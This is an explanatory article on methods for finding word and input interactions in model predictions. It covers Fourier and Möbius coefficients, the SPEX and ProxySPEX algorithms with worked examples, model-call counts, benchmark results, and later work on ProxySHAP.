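*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* uses Integrated Gradients only to select a small set of influential words in film reviews and reading-comprehension questions. It then computes the interactions among those words exactly. This makes the calculation feasible, but it assumes that words with strong interactions also have high single scores. In the invented example, "fails" has a Shapley value of zero, so a selection based on Shapley values would discard it and miss its interaction with "never".

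## How can a method find the important combinations without listing them all?

Measuring every pair of words separately is wasteful if only a few pairs interact. Medical testing has the same problem when few people are infected. In 1943, Robert Dorfman pointed out that an army could find soldiers with syphilis using fewer tests if it mixed blood samples from many soldiers and tested the mixture. A negative result clears everyone whose blood is in the mixture.

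In *Learning to Understand*, Kang and colleagues applied this idea to interactions. The output of each masked run is a sum of coefficients, so it mixes many effects. Their 2024 method chooses masks that let a computer separate the few large Möbius coefficients from the mixture. On artificial functions with 1,000 inputs and 100 nonzero coefficients, it recovered all 100 from roughly 100,000 of the 10^301 masked versions.

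The method fails on real models because small disturbances in the outputs become large errors in the coefficients. In 2025, Kang and colleagues published a successor, SPEX (Spectral Explainer), which mixes Fourier coefficients instead of Möbius coefficients.

### The Fourier form

In the Möbius form, a group contributes to the output only when all its inputs are present. In the Fourier form, every group contributes to every output, and masking changes only the sign of its contribution. The sign is plus if the masked version keeps an even number of the group's inputs, and minus if it keeps an odd number. With G(T) as the Fourier coefficient of group T,

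f(S) = Σ (−1)^(number of inputs in both S and T) · G(T), summed over all groups T.

To find a coefficient, one multiplies all 2^n outputs by the same signs and takes the average:

G(T) = (1/2^n) · Σ (−1)^(number of inputs in both S and T) · f(S), summed over all sets S.

The table shows the signs for the invented "never fails" numbers, with the resulting coefficients in the last row.

| Kept | f | Empty set | "never" | "fails" | Pair |
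|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither word | +1 | + | + | + | + |
| "never" only | −1 | + | − | + | − |
| "fails" only | −2 | + | + | − | − |
| both words | +2 | + | − | − | + |
| **Coefficient** | | **0** | **−0.5** | **0** | **1.5** |

The coefficient for the pair is (1 + 1 + 2 + 2)/4 = 1.5. Applying the signs in the "both words" row to the coefficients and adding the results gives back the output for both words, 0 + 0.5 − 0 + 1.5 = 2.

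The coefficient of "fails" is zero because the word's two effects, −3 and +3, cancel. The coefficient of "never" is negative, but the word raises the output by 1 on average because keeping the word changes its term from −0.5 to +0.5.

The Möbius coefficient of a group T is the sum of the Fourier coefficients G over all groups that contain T, including T itself, multiplied by (−2)^|T|. For the pair, this gives (−2)² × 1.5 = 6, the interaction from before. For "never" it gives −2 × (−0.5 + 1.5) = −2, and for "fails" it gives −2 × (0 + 1.5) = −3.

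Multiplying only G(T) by (−2)^|T| gives the Banzhaf interaction index. In the two-word example, this index equals the Möbius coefficient for the pair, because there are no other inputs to provide a context. In a long prompt the two can differ a great deal, because the Banzhaf index averages over contexts and the Möbius coefficient uses only the empty one.

### Why the Möbius form amplifies noise

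In a model with ten inputs, independent errors of σ in the outputs produce an error of 32σ in the Möbius coefficient of the full group, as calculated earlier. The Fourier coefficient of the same group is a similar sum divided by 1,024, so its error is σ/32.

Converting the Fourier coefficient of this group back into a Möbius coefficient would multiply the error by 2^10 and bring it back to 32σ. SPEX has an advantage because it first finds the few large Fourier coefficients and discards the rest, along with their noise, before converting the result into whichever interaction index the user wants.

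A real model has many small coefficients, which disturb the measurements a method uses to find the large ones. In this sense, even a model that always gives the same output for the same prompt has noise.

The effect of noise depends on the goal. Van Doornmalen, Molina and colleagues (2026), in *Tight $L_\infty$ Sample Complexity for Low-Degree and Sparse Boolean Polynomials*, study how many calls it takes to predict the model's output on every masked version of the input to within a fixed error. For a function of n inputs with s nonzero Fourier coefficients, where s is at most n, the number of calls grows roughly like n·s without noise and n·s² with it. With 1,000 inputs and 100 coefficients, that gives 100,000 and 10 million, ignoring constant factors. Choosing each mask based on earlier results does not remove the difference.

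SPEX can use fewer calls because it only requires the average error over all 2^n masked versions of the prompt to be small. Its prediction for any one version, including the full prompt, can therefore be far off.

### Mixing coefficients on purpose

A small example shows how SPEX finds a group without checking every possible group. Suppose the inputs are four words of the review: "acting", "never", "fails" and "impress". There are then 16 masked versions of the review and 16 Fourier coefficients. Suppose only three coefficients are nonzero: −0.5 for "never", 1.5 for "never" and "fails" together, and −1 for "impress". The last coefficient means that "impress" adds 1 to the output when kept and subtracts 1 when masked.

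Now take two switches, P and Q. Connect "never" and "impress" to P, and "fails" and "acting" to Q. Turning on a switch keeps its words. The two switches have four settings, so they require four model calls:

| Switches on | Words kept | f |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0 |
| P | "never", "impress" | 0 |
| Q | "acting", "fails" | −3 |
| P and Q | all four | +3 |

We can treat the switches as if they were the inputs and compute four Fourier coefficients from these four outputs. The coefficients are 0 for the empty set, −1.5 for P, 0 for Q, and 1.5 for P and Q together.

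Each of these numbers is the sum of four of the original 16 coefficients, so it can be thought of as a bin holding four coefficients. "Never" and "impress" always change together with P, so their coefficients of −0.5 and −1 both fall into the P bin and add up to −1.5. The coefficient of the pair "never" and "fails" falls into the bin for P and Q. Three other pairs fall into the same bin, but their coefficients are zero, so the total is 1.5, the coefficient of "never" and "fails" alone.

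Engineers call this mixing "aliasing" and usually try to prevent it. SPEX builds on *SPRIGHT* (2015), which instead treats the mixture as a code and recovers the large coefficients from it one at a time. The original SPRIGHT algorithm failed on every problem Kang and colleagues tried, so they modified it substantially.

### Identifying the group in a bin

The 1.5 shows that a pair in the bin for P and Q matters, but not which of the four. To find out, the method repeats the four calls with a single word flipped, so that versions that kept the word now mask it and versions that masked it now keep it. Flipping a word reverses the sign of every coefficient whose group contains it and leaves the others unchanged.

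Flipping "never" changes the bin from 1.5 to −1.5, so the group contains "never". Flipping "fails" also reverses the sign, but flipping "acting" or "impress" does not, so the group must be "never" and "fails".

Flipping "never" changes the P bin differently, from −1.5 to −0.5. If the bin held only one coefficient, the flip would either leave its value unchanged or reverse its sign, so the bin must hold at least two.

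A second set of connections helps to separate them. It connects "never" to P, "fails" and "acting" to Q, and "impress" to both. A word stays in the text if an odd number of its switches are on, so turning on both switches masks "impress". The four outputs are now 0, 0, −1 and +1, and the bins are 0 for the empty set, −0.5 for P, 0 for Q and 0.5 for both. This time "never" is alone in the P bin, and flips confirm it.

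Subtracting the −0.5 for "never" from the P bin of the first set now leaves −1.5 + 0.5 = −1. After the same correction to the flipped runs, the value changes sign only when "impress" is flipped, so −1 is the coefficient of "impress". This recovers the last coefficient even though "impress" shared a bin with "never" in the first set and with the pair in the second.

SPEX repeats this process until no bin yields anything new. Whenever it identifies a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from the corresponding bin in every set, which may leave another coefficient alone in one of those bins. It combines estimates of the same coefficient from different bins. This procedure is called message passing because the estimates can be pictured as passing back and forth between bins and coefficients.

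None of this saves work with four words. There are only 16 different masked versions, but the method takes 40 calls because it runs two sets of four settings once without flips and once for each of the four flipped words.

### From two switches to eight

For longer texts, SPEX uses eight switches and connects each input to each switch with probability one half. The switches have 2^8 = 256 possible settings, so there are 256 bins. With 1,000 inputs, about 4 × 10^298 coefficients fall into each bin. The method works only if nearly all of these coefficients are close to zero.

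Suppose that 100 coefficients are large and fall into the bins at random. Each then has a 68% chance of being alone in its bin. SPEX uses three sets of connections, which raises the chance of being alone in at least one set to about 97%. If 1,000 coefficients were large, these chances would be only 2% and 6%, and SPEX would find few coefficients to subtract.

Flipping the inputs one at a time would also take too many calls. With 1,000 inputs, three sets and 256 settings, it would take 768,768 calls, more than measuring every pair directly. SPEX has to flip many inputs at once and work out the group from the pattern of sign changes.

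If each group had only one member, ten flips would be enough to identify it. With the inputs numbered in binary, the first flip would reverse every input whose number has a 1 as its first digit, the second every input with a 1 as its second digit, and so on. The sign would change only on the flips where that member's digit is 1, which gives its number.

This fails for pairs. Flipping both members of a pair leaves the sign unchanged, so inputs 3 (011) and 5 (101) together produce the pattern 110, the same pattern as input 6. The flips have to give every small group its own pattern.

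Kang and colleagues found suitable flips in BCH codes, a type of error-correcting code used in digital communication. A sender adds check bits to a message, and the receiver uses them to find and correct up to t wrong bits. SPEX gives the decoder a message of 1,000 zeros, with the observed sign changes as the check bits. The decoder identifies the zeros that should have been ones, and their positions correspond to the members of the group. It calculates these positions with a standard algorithm called Berlekamp–Massey, without searching through the possible groups.

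The number of flips is about t · log₂(n). Kang and colleagues set t to 5 because most large coefficients in their experiments involved fewer than five inputs. Small coefficients in the same bin can cause SPEX to misread some signs. Decoding is certain to work if the number of inputs in the group plus the number of misread signs is at most five. This allows up to three misread signs for a pair and none for a group of five.

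SPEX reduces such failures by having the decoder also try the opposite sign when a value is close to zero, because the sign is then unclear. It then checks that the group it found belongs in that bin. A random wrong group would pass this check only once in 256 times.

The limit of five caps the order, as the interaction indices in the previous section do, but raising it takes much less computation than raising theirs. A limit of ten would roughly double the number of flips, whereas a method that lists all groups of ten would have to go through about 2.6 × 10^23 of them.

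### The number of model calls

With C sets of connections and b switches, SPEX needs about C · 2^b · t · log₂(n) model calls. For 1,000 inputs, this is

3 × 256 × 5 × 9.97 ≈ 38,000.

The exact number is slightly higher, at 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 calls, because a BCH code for this many inputs requires 55 flips and SPEX also needs the unflipped runs. There are 8.25 × 10^12 groups of five inputs, or about 190 million for each call.

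If each call takes one second and costs a tenth of a cent, explaining one prompt with SPEX would take 12 hours and cost $43, while measuring all pairs would take 5.8 days and cost $500. SPEX chooses all its masks in advance, so many copies of the model could process them at the same time.

The length of the text has little effect on the number of calls. SPEX makes 31,488 calls for 100 inputs and 43,008 for any number of inputs from 974 to 1,992. The number of large coefficients matters more, because each additional switch doubles both the number of bins and the number of calls.

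SPEX is unnecessary for a small insurance model, because with up to 14 inputs, running all 2^n masked versions takes fewer calls. For somewhat larger problems with low-order interactions, Kang and colleagues suggest listing every Fourier term up to the chosen order and fitting them all in one regression that favours solutions with few terms. In their experience, this usually predicts a model's outputs better than the same kind of regression on Möbius terms.

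### Predicting masked outputs

The result of SPEX is a surrogate, a simpler function that contains only the coefficients it found. To test it, Kang and colleagues compared its predictions f̂(S) with the model's real outputs on 10,000 new random masks per text. They measured faithfulness as

R² = 1 − Σ (f̂(S) − f(S))² / Σ (f(S) − average f)².

A value of 1 means the surrogate predicts every output perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always predicting the average output.

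They used three datasets:

- Sentiment consists of 160 film reviews with between 8 and 2,047 words. Each word is an input, and the model is DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that others had adapted to judge sentiment.
- HotpotQA contributes 100 questions about Wikipedia articles, with up to 127 sentences as inputs.
- DROP contributes 100 questions that require adding, counting or sorting facts from a passage, with words as inputs.

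For both question-answering datasets, the model was Llama-3.2-3B, an open model from Meta, and the value function was the log probability of its original answer.

The baselines included three single-input methods: KernelSHAP, Banzhaf values, and LIME, which fits a simple sum mainly to versions with few masked words. They also included three interaction indices: Faith-Shap, Shapley–Taylor, and Faith-Banzhaf, a variant of Faith-Shap that gives every masked version the same weight. Kang and colleagues ran these indices up to the highest order that was feasible at each length. The table shows average R² for a selection of lengths.

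| Dataset | Inputs | SPEX | Best single-input method | Best interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Sentiment | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | too slow |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.48 | too slow |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
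| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | too slow |

SPEX had a higher R² than every single-input method at every length. Its advantage over methods that list all groups is less clear. Faith-Banzhaf was slightly ahead on HotpotQA questions with 16 to 63 sentences, and SPEX's main advantage is that it also works on longer texts, where listing becomes too slow. Kang and colleagues report in their abstract an improvement of up to 20% over single-input methods on large inputs. On the longest reviews, SPEX's R² of 0.71 is 20% higher than a single-input method's 0.59, but the absolute difference is only 0.12.

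On Sentiment, R² fell steadily as reviews got longer. The average number of terms in the surrogate also fell, from 370 for the shortest reviews to 82 for the longest. A surrogate for a review of more than 1,000 words therefore had far fewer terms than a list of single scores, and still predicted the outputs better. But it left 29% of the variation unexplained, and the figure was 45% for the longest DROP passages.

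KernelSHAP's R² averaged −17.31 on the longest reviews, much worse than always guessing the mean output. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Shapley values are designed to add up to the total change in output, not to predict the output for randomly masked versions of the text. Nearly all random masks of a long text remove about half its words, so a high R² does not guarantee a good description of the model near the full prompt.

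With four switches instead of eight, SPEX needs only a sixteenth as many calls, or 2,688 for a text of 1,000 words. It still often predicted outputs better than single scores or pair scores did. Indices of order 3 and 4 often didn't have enough data for a good fit with so few calls.

Kang and colleagues also found that, on the reviews, running time rose steeply with the number of words for the other interaction indices but not for SPEX. On DROP and HotpotQA, Shapley–Taylor did not finish within 30 minutes.

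### Finding the inputs that matter

A surrogate can predict outputs well but still do poorly at identifying which inputs to change. Kang and colleagues therefore used each surrogate to choose the r inputs whose removal should change the output most, masked those inputs, and measured the actual change. For texts with 32 to 63 inputs, SPEX did about as well as pair-based methods on Sentiment and better than all other methods on DROP and HotpotQA. On longer texts, it did better than the single-input methods.

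This test is useful because it starts from the full prompt and masks only a few inputs. It is also demanding, because a search for the largest predicted change tends to pick the masks on which the surrogate is most wrong. Van Doornmalen and colleagues give this as their reason for wanting a small error everywhere.

In HotpotQA, annotators marked the sentences needed for each answer, so methods can be compared with human judgement. Kang and colleagues took the ten strongest interactions from each method and calculated what share of the sentences in them the annotators had marked. SPEX scored higher than Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf of order 3 at every number of model calls, and it came close to its best score with relatively few calls.

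However, the score is weak evidence of whether a method finds combinations. A method gets full credit for a marked sentence it reports by itself, so it can score well without finding which sentences work together. The annotators also marked what a person would need to answer the question, but a language model may have learned some of those facts in training.

Sanchez and Yu (2026) raise a similar objection in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, although Yu helped develop SPEX. They assess interpretation methods on five levels of evidence and give SPEX a partial pass on three. They point out that the annotations do not show how the sentences combine, and that the developers tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets. The other two levels, which they consider unaddressed, are whether different people would understand its results in the same way and whether new experiments have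 confirmed what it found.

### The altered trolley problem

The trolley problem comes closest to such an experiment. In the altered version, the trolley is heading away from five people tied to the track, and pulling the lever could redirect it. Pulling may also cause physical strain because "you haven't yet stretched". When asked whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" is true or false, GPT-4o mini answered "false" 92.1% of the time, although the statement is clearly true.

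The value function was the log probability of "True" minus that of "False". The text's 47 words form 178,365 groups of four, and SPEX picked out the one described earlier: both occurrences of "trolley", with "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the original dilemma too well and reacted to its typical wording. The synonym test by Butler and colleagues nearly eliminated the errors, which supports this explanation, but it covered only one prompt and one model.

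Llama-3.2-3B did almost as badly, answering correctly in 11.8% of 1,000 attempts, but for different reasons. SPEX found a strong interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet", and negative effects of many single words in the last sentence. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, but the negative single-word effects could account for this modest improvement without any interaction. SPEX also found a strong negative interaction between "trolley" and the first word of the text, "A", which is hard to interpret.

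In another case study, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, a model that combines language and vision, described a photograph as a dog playing with a basketball. The inputs were 48 patches of the photograph, and masking a patch meant blurring it. Patches showing the dog interacted positively with patches showing the ball, so together they raised the probability of this description by more than the sum of their separate effects. Patches showing different parts of the dog interacted negatively, probably because one part was enough to recognise the dog.

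The models in all these experiments are small or old by 2026 standards. DistilBERT dates from 2019, the Llama model has only three billion parameters, and GPT-4o mini came out in 2024. A newer model might combine more distant parts of a prompt or rely on larger groups of inputs, and either could make its outputs harder to describe with a few hundred terms.

### When SPEX fails

Kang and colleagues state that SPEX can fail if a model's outputs are not sparse, that is, if more than a small number of coefficients are large. They tested the method in practice but left a theoretical analysis for later, so there is no guarantee that it will work for a given prompt.

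Whether a function is sparse also depends on the form it is written in. The earlier A-B-C example, in which the output is 1 only when all three inputs are present, has a single Möbius coefficient but eight Fourier coefficients, each +1/8 or −1/8. SPEX can handle eight terms, but if the output required ten inputs instead of three, there would be 1,024 Fourier coefficients, each about 0.001 in size, spread over groups of up to ten inputs. SPEX would almost certainly miss them, and a test with random masks would barely reveal the failure, because only one random mask in 1,024 keeps all ten inputs.

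Even when SPEX works, a person still has to interpret its results. Kang and colleagues note that reading through interactions by hand is slow and that the best way to display them differs between text and images. A list of 82 terms is short compared with 10^301 possible groups, but it is still long for someone who wants to know why a model rated a film review as positive.

The remaining obstacle is the number of model calls. Explaining 1,000 prompts of 1,000 words each would take 43 million calls. Butler and colleagues think even the tens of thousands needed for a single prompt may be impractical with large models, so they developed a successor, ProxySPEX, that needs fewer.

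## Can a simpler model reduce the number of model calls?

SPEX makes 43,008 calls to the large model to explain a prompt of 1,000 words. One way to reduce this number is to train a small model that needs little compute to predict the large model's outputs when parts of the prompt are masked, and then look for interactions in the small model. Only producing the training data requires calls to the large model. ProxySPEX, the 2025 successor to SPEX, uses boosted decision trees as the small model, which insurers also use to predict claims.

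### From masked outputs to boosted trees

Butler and colleagues describe the method in four steps:

1. Mask the prompt at random many times, so that every choice of words to keep is equally likely.
2. Run the large model once on each masked version and record its output.
3. Train boosted trees to predict the output from the list of words kept.
4. Convert the trees into Fourier coefficients and keep the largest ones.

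The training data form a table with one row per masked version and one column per word. A decision tree splits the rows by whether they keep a certain word, then splits each group by another word, and so on. Each final group, or leaf, predicts one number. As before, boosting fits each new tree to the errors that remain after the earlier trees.

The explainable boosting machine restricts each small tree to one or two chosen factors. In ProxySPEX, a tree may split on any words, so it can contain interactions of any order up to its depth. Butler and colleagues tried 500, 1,000 and 5,000 trees, with depth limited to three, limited to five or unlimited. They chose among these settings by cross-validation, which tests each setting on rows left out of training. As an optional last step, they re-estimate the retained coefficients by regression on the recorded outputs if this lowers the cross-validation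 error.

### Reading interactions off a tree

A tree for the invented "never fails" numbers could split first on "never" and then, in both branches, on "fails". Its four leaves would be +1 for neither word, −2 for "fails" alone, −1 for "never" alone and +2 for both.

The conversion works upwards from the leaves. At each split, half the sum of the "masked" and "kept" values is the part that does not depend on the split word, and half the difference (masked minus kept) is the part that changes sign when the word switches between masked and kept. With "never" masked, the split on "fails" has a half-sum of (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5 and a half-difference of (1 − (−2))/2 = 1.5. The table shows these numbers for both halves of the tree, followed by the results of applying the same rule to the split on "never".

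| | Constant part | "fails" part |
|---|---|---|
| "never" masked | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| "never" kept | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| **Half the sum** | 0 (empty set) | 0 ("fails") |
| **Half the difference** | −0.5 ("never") | 1.5 (pair) |

The last two rows contain the same four Fourier coefficients that came from averaging the outputs with plus and minus signs. For many trees, each coefficient is the sum of the corresponding coefficients of the individual trees.

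Two words can interact in a tree only if they lie on the same path from the root to a leaf. Suppose the tree still splits first on "never", but its next split depends on the result:

| "never" | Next split | Output if masked | Output if kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| masked | "impress" | 0 | +1 |
| kept | "fails" | −1 | +2 |

The output depends on "impress" but not "fails" when "never" is masked, and on "fails" but not "impress" when "never" is kept. The effect of "fails" therefore doesn't depend on "impress" in either case, so their interaction is zero in every context. "Never" shares a path with each of them and interacts with both.

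A path with five splits contains at most five words, which form ten pairs, ten triples, five groups of four and one group of five. These numbers are the same for a prompt of 50 words and a prompt of 50,000. A tree of depth five has up to 32 paths, but they share their upper splits, so the whole tree contains at most 98 pairs. All other pairs of words in the prompt have zero interaction in that tree, so nobody has to check them. To choose a split, the training algorithm compares the 1,000 words one at a time, without going through the pairs.

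Thousands of trees can still contain many coefficients. Butler and colleagues found that about 200 of them were as faithful as the full set for film reviews and captioned images.

### Why trees suit hierarchical interactions

The training algorithm is greedy, meaning that at each step it chooses the split that most reduces the squared error, without considering later splits. In the "never fails" example, the squared errors around the average add up to 10. Splitting on "never" reduces this total to 9. Splitting on "fails" would not reduce it, because the average output is zero whether the sentence keeps "fails" or not. The algorithm therefore splits on "never" first and then on "fails", which removes the remaining error. The weak effect of "never" on its own leads the algorithm to the strong interaction.

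This works whenever the subgroups of a strong interaction also have effects, a property called hierarchy. Many interactions have this property in the Fourier form even if they seem to lack it in the Möbius form. In the A-B-C example, where the output is 1 only with all three inputs, every subgroup has a nonzero Fourier coefficient, but only the triple has a nonzero Möbius coefficient. Splitting a tree on A gives an average output of 1/4 with A and 0 without it. Among the versions with A, splitting on B gives averages of 1/2 with B and 0 without it, and a third split on C completes the tree.

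Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, worked out how much hierarchy greedy trees need. Their condition comes from research on neural networks, in *The merged-staircase property* (2022). It requires that the groups with nonzero Fourier coefficients can be ordered so that each group adds at most one input that no earlier group contains. The groups {1}, {2} and {1, 2, 3} meet the condition, even though no pair is among them. The group {1, 2} alone does not, because it adds two new inputs at once.

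If a function depends on only a few inputs and meets the condition, the number of samples a greedy tree needs grows with the logarithm of n, except at some special values of the coefficients. If the function does not meet the condition, the number grows exponentially with n. The theorem assumes that every input is on or off with equal probability. Random masking produces exactly this kind of data, though Tan and colleagues concede that real datasets are unlikely to look like this. The assumption that only a few inputs matter is harder to accept for a language model, because its output may depend slightly on almost every word.

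A weak step in the hierarchy makes learning slow. In one of the paper's examples, the coefficient is a for {1}, the weak step, and 1 for both {2} and {1, 2, 3}. A greedy tree then needs at least on the order of 1/a² samples. With a = 0.01, this is about 10,000 masked versions, ignoring constant factors, even though the coefficient for {1, 2, 3} is a hundred times as large as the one for {1}.

A long prompt can contain several such hierarchies in different places, and the model's output is roughly their sum. Boosting can fit different parts of the sum with different trees, whereas every tree in a random forest, another common method, has to fit the whole sum. Butler and colleagues found that boosted trees predicted the outputs much better than random forests, neural networks or a regression on single inputs, both on film reviews and on artificial hierarchical functions.

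### Tests on text and images

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on four datasets:

| Dataset | Inputs per case | Cases | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 256–512 words | 20 | DistilBERT |
| HotpotQA | 64–128 sentences | 50 | Llama |
| DROP | 256–512 words | 50 | Llama |
| MS-COCO | 60–85 image patches and caption words | 50 | CLIP |

CLIP measures how well a caption fits an image. The main text lists Llama models with eight billion parameters for the two question-answering datasets, but the appendix lists one with three billion.

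Butler and colleagues used α · n · log₂(n) model calls, with α set to 2, 4, 6 or 8. For 500 words, this gives between 9,000 and 36,000 calls. The formula is a rule of thumb from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a few large coefficients from a limited number of measurements. In that theory, the number of measurements grows with the number of large coefficients times the logarithm of the number of candidates. Butler and colleagues assume that the number of large coefficients is proportional to n, and they acknowledge that the theory does not directly apply.

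The ProxySPEX paper compares its method with LASSO, a linear regression that gives each input one coefficient and sets many of the small ones to zero. LASSO is a much stronger baseline than KernelSHAP, whose R² on long reviews was far below zero. On 1,000 new masks per case, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO on average, depending on the number of calls. With more calls, LASSO, which cannot represent interactions, eventually stopped improving, while ProxySPEX continued to improve.

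In the removal test, each method chooses which inputs to mask. Masking ProxySPEX's choices changed the output over 20% more than masking LASSO's. With the same number of calls, SPEX beat LASSO only on the film reviews.

The main result is that SPEX needed about ten times as many calls as ProxySPEX to reach the same faithfulness. Butler and colleagues measured this on the film reviews and on MS-COCO. The saving does not follow from the formulas for the number of calls. SPEX needs about 3,840 · log₂(n) calls in the design described earlier, and dividing the ProxySPEX budget by this leaves α · n / 3,840. As prompts get longer, the ProxySPEX budget therefore grows faster than the SPEX design:

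| Inputs (n) | ProxySPEX, α = 2 | ProxySPEX, α = 8 | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,300 | 5,300 | 31,000 |
| 500 | 9,000 | 36,000 | 39,000 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 | 43,000 |
| 2,000 | 44,000 | 175,000 | 47,000 |

The text experiments do not show a tenfold reduction in calls at 1,000 words, though one is possible. It would cut the number of calls from 43,000 to 4,300, which would cost about $4 at a tenth of a cent per call. This corresponds to an α of 0.43, far below the lowest value in the experiments, and the longest texts had only 512 words.

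The saving in time was also smaller than the saving in calls, because training the trees takes longer than decoding in SPEX. ProxySPEX was about three times as fast on the film reviews and five times as fast with CLIP, which is larger than DistilBERT. With a large language model that takes a second per call, the calls would take up most of the running time, and the saving in time should be closer to tenfold.

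### Attention heads and training images

The same method works for any function of sets. Butler and colleagues applied it to the 96 attention heads in three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B, using the model's accuracy on 120 questions about American history as the value function. They switched off random sets of heads 5,000 times, which took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor, and used the fitted function to decide which heads to keep. On the remaining 111 questions, the model was more accurate with ProxySPEX's choices than with LASSO's or with the best of 5,000 random sets. Interactions between heads in the same layer accounted for more of the variation in the deeper layers.

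In the other study, the inputs were the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset for image recognition. A "model call" here means training a new model on half of the images, and Butler and colleagues reused 300,000 such models from earlier research. ProxySPEX found near-duplicate images whose joint effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects, and images of different classes that together helped to classify a test image. The study shows that the method can run at this scale, with 1.25 billion possible pairs of images. However, the evidence for the interactions is mostly visual, and the researchers acknowledge that their rule for labelling interactions is sometimes wrong.

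### Exact scores from the trees

Computing Shapley interactions requires converting the Fourier coefficients, and a tree of depth d can have up to 4^d of them, which is about a thousand at depth five and a million at depth ten. The version of ProxySPEX in a widely used software package therefore keeps only the largest coefficients, enough to account for 95% of the total sum of squares. The dropped coefficients are small, but together they can noticeably affect an interaction score.

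ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues released in May 2026 and later revised, skips the Fourier form and calculates the scores directly from the leaves. Take a group of words and a leaf whose path contains the whole group. Apart from the group, the path requires a words to be present and b words to be masked. The leaf's contribution to the group's Shapley interaction score is its value multiplied by

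± 1 / [(a + b + 1) · C(a + b, a)].

The sign is minus if the path masks an odd number of the group's words. A leaf contributes nothing unless its path splits on every word in the group.

In the "never fails" tree, the path to each leaf contains one word besides "never", so the weight for "never" is 1/2. The two leaves for sentences without "never" contribute −0.5 and +1, and so do the two leaves for sentences with it. The total is +1, the same Shapley value as before. For the pair, a and b are both zero and the weight is 1, so the contributions add up to 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 6, which is the interaction. Similar formulas exist for the Banzhaf index, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap.

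Each score takes one pass through the leaves, however deep the trees are. On nine datasets, this was between two and more than 10,000 times as fast as using Fourier coefficients. The only exception was for triples in trees of depth three, where the Fourier method was sometimes slightly faster. This step doesn't call the large model, so the faster method saves computing time but not model calls. Accordingly, Thies and colleagues found that ProxySHAP's advantage over ProxySPEX in total running time shrank when each model call was slow.

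### Correcting what the trees miss

The scores are exact for the trees, but the trees only approximate the large model, so ProxySHAP can add a correction. Because these indices are additive, a group's score for the large model equals its score for the trees plus its score for the difference between the two models' outputs. That difference is already known for every masked version in the training data, so the correction needs no further calls. ProxySHAP estimates the correction with maximum sample reuse, in which every output contributes to every score. With all 2^n outputs, the corrected scores would be exact.

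With fewer outputs, the correction removes some of the trees' error but adds noise. The noise is proportional to the size of the remaining differences, and for groups of two or more its variance can grow as n^(k−1). If the trees are never wrong by more than 0.1, the prompt has 1,000 words and 10,000 outputs are available, the variance factors given earlier limit the standard error of the correction to about 0.004 for single scores, 0.045 for pairs and 0.7 for triples. This noise is harmless for a single word, but for a triple it could be seven times as large as the largest error in the trees' predictions.

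These limits are only a guide, because the theorem does not account for ProxySHAP using the same outputs to train the trees and to correct them. Using separate outputs for the two steps made the results worse.

Tests on 32 datasets followed the expected pattern. The correction reliably improved estimates of single Shapley values. For Shapley interactions between pairs, it helped in problems with up to 90 inputs if there were enough model calls. For triples, it made the estimates worse above 30 inputs, even with many calls. For Banzhaf interactions between pairs, it stopped helping at about 35 inputs with 35,000 calls, although their variance grows more slowly with n.

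Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for problems with fewer than 30 inputs. Larger problems should use far more than n^(k−1) calls, which meant more than 10,000 in their medium-sized problems. For triples among 1,000 words, that means far more than a million calls. The correction also gives nearly every group a nonzero score, so a user who wanted a short list of pairs among those words would get nearly all 499,500.

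### The benchmark of 54 datasets

Thies and colleagues compared ProxySHAP with ProxySPEX, KernelSHAP-IQ and other methods on 54 datasets, usually explaining 30 cases in each. They measured the squared error of the interaction scores relative to the sum of the squared true scores. To get the true scores, they ran the model on every masked version of each case for most problems with up to 25 inputs. For larger tables of data, the explained models were themselves boosted trees, and the researchers calculated the true scores directly from those trees.

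ProxySHAP had the lowest error on most datasets, often by several orders of magnitude. Previously, ProxySPEX had been the best method with few model calls and KernelSHAP-IQ the best with many. ProxySHAP generally beat both, though KernelSHAP-IQ still had the lowest error for pairs on some datasets with 33 to 36 inputs when it had enough calls. For triples, ProxySHAP's variants beat all other methods at every number of calls. In a few cases, the best variant used a regression with interaction terms instead of the trees.

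In the comparison with ProxySPEX, Thies and colleagues gave both methods the same trees, so the benchmark mainly compares two ways of computing scores from them. They used standard settings of 100 trees of depth six, whereas Butler and colleagues had chosen among settings with at least 500 trees. On COIL 2000, a dataset with 85 inputs, keeping 99.9% of the sum of squares still discarded more than 48% of the Fourier coefficients, and ProxySPEX hardly improved.

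For language models, the choice of datasets matters more. Of the 54 datasets, 46 are tables, five contain images and two contain molecules. Only one contains text. It consists of film reviews with 14 inputs each, and the model being explained is DistilBERT. Three datasets have more than 1,000 inputs (1,024, 1,617 and 1,776), and in all three a tree model is used to explain another tree model. Thies and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour their method, but point out that the method kept its advantage on other kinds of model.

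The largest of those tests on a real model used CLIP, with 60 to 72 image patches and words per case. On 200 captioned images, ProxySHAP without the correction found influential inputs better than both ProxySPEX and a regression designed for this task. ProxySPEX took about ten times as long, and the correction slowed ProxySHAP by a similar amount without improving its results.

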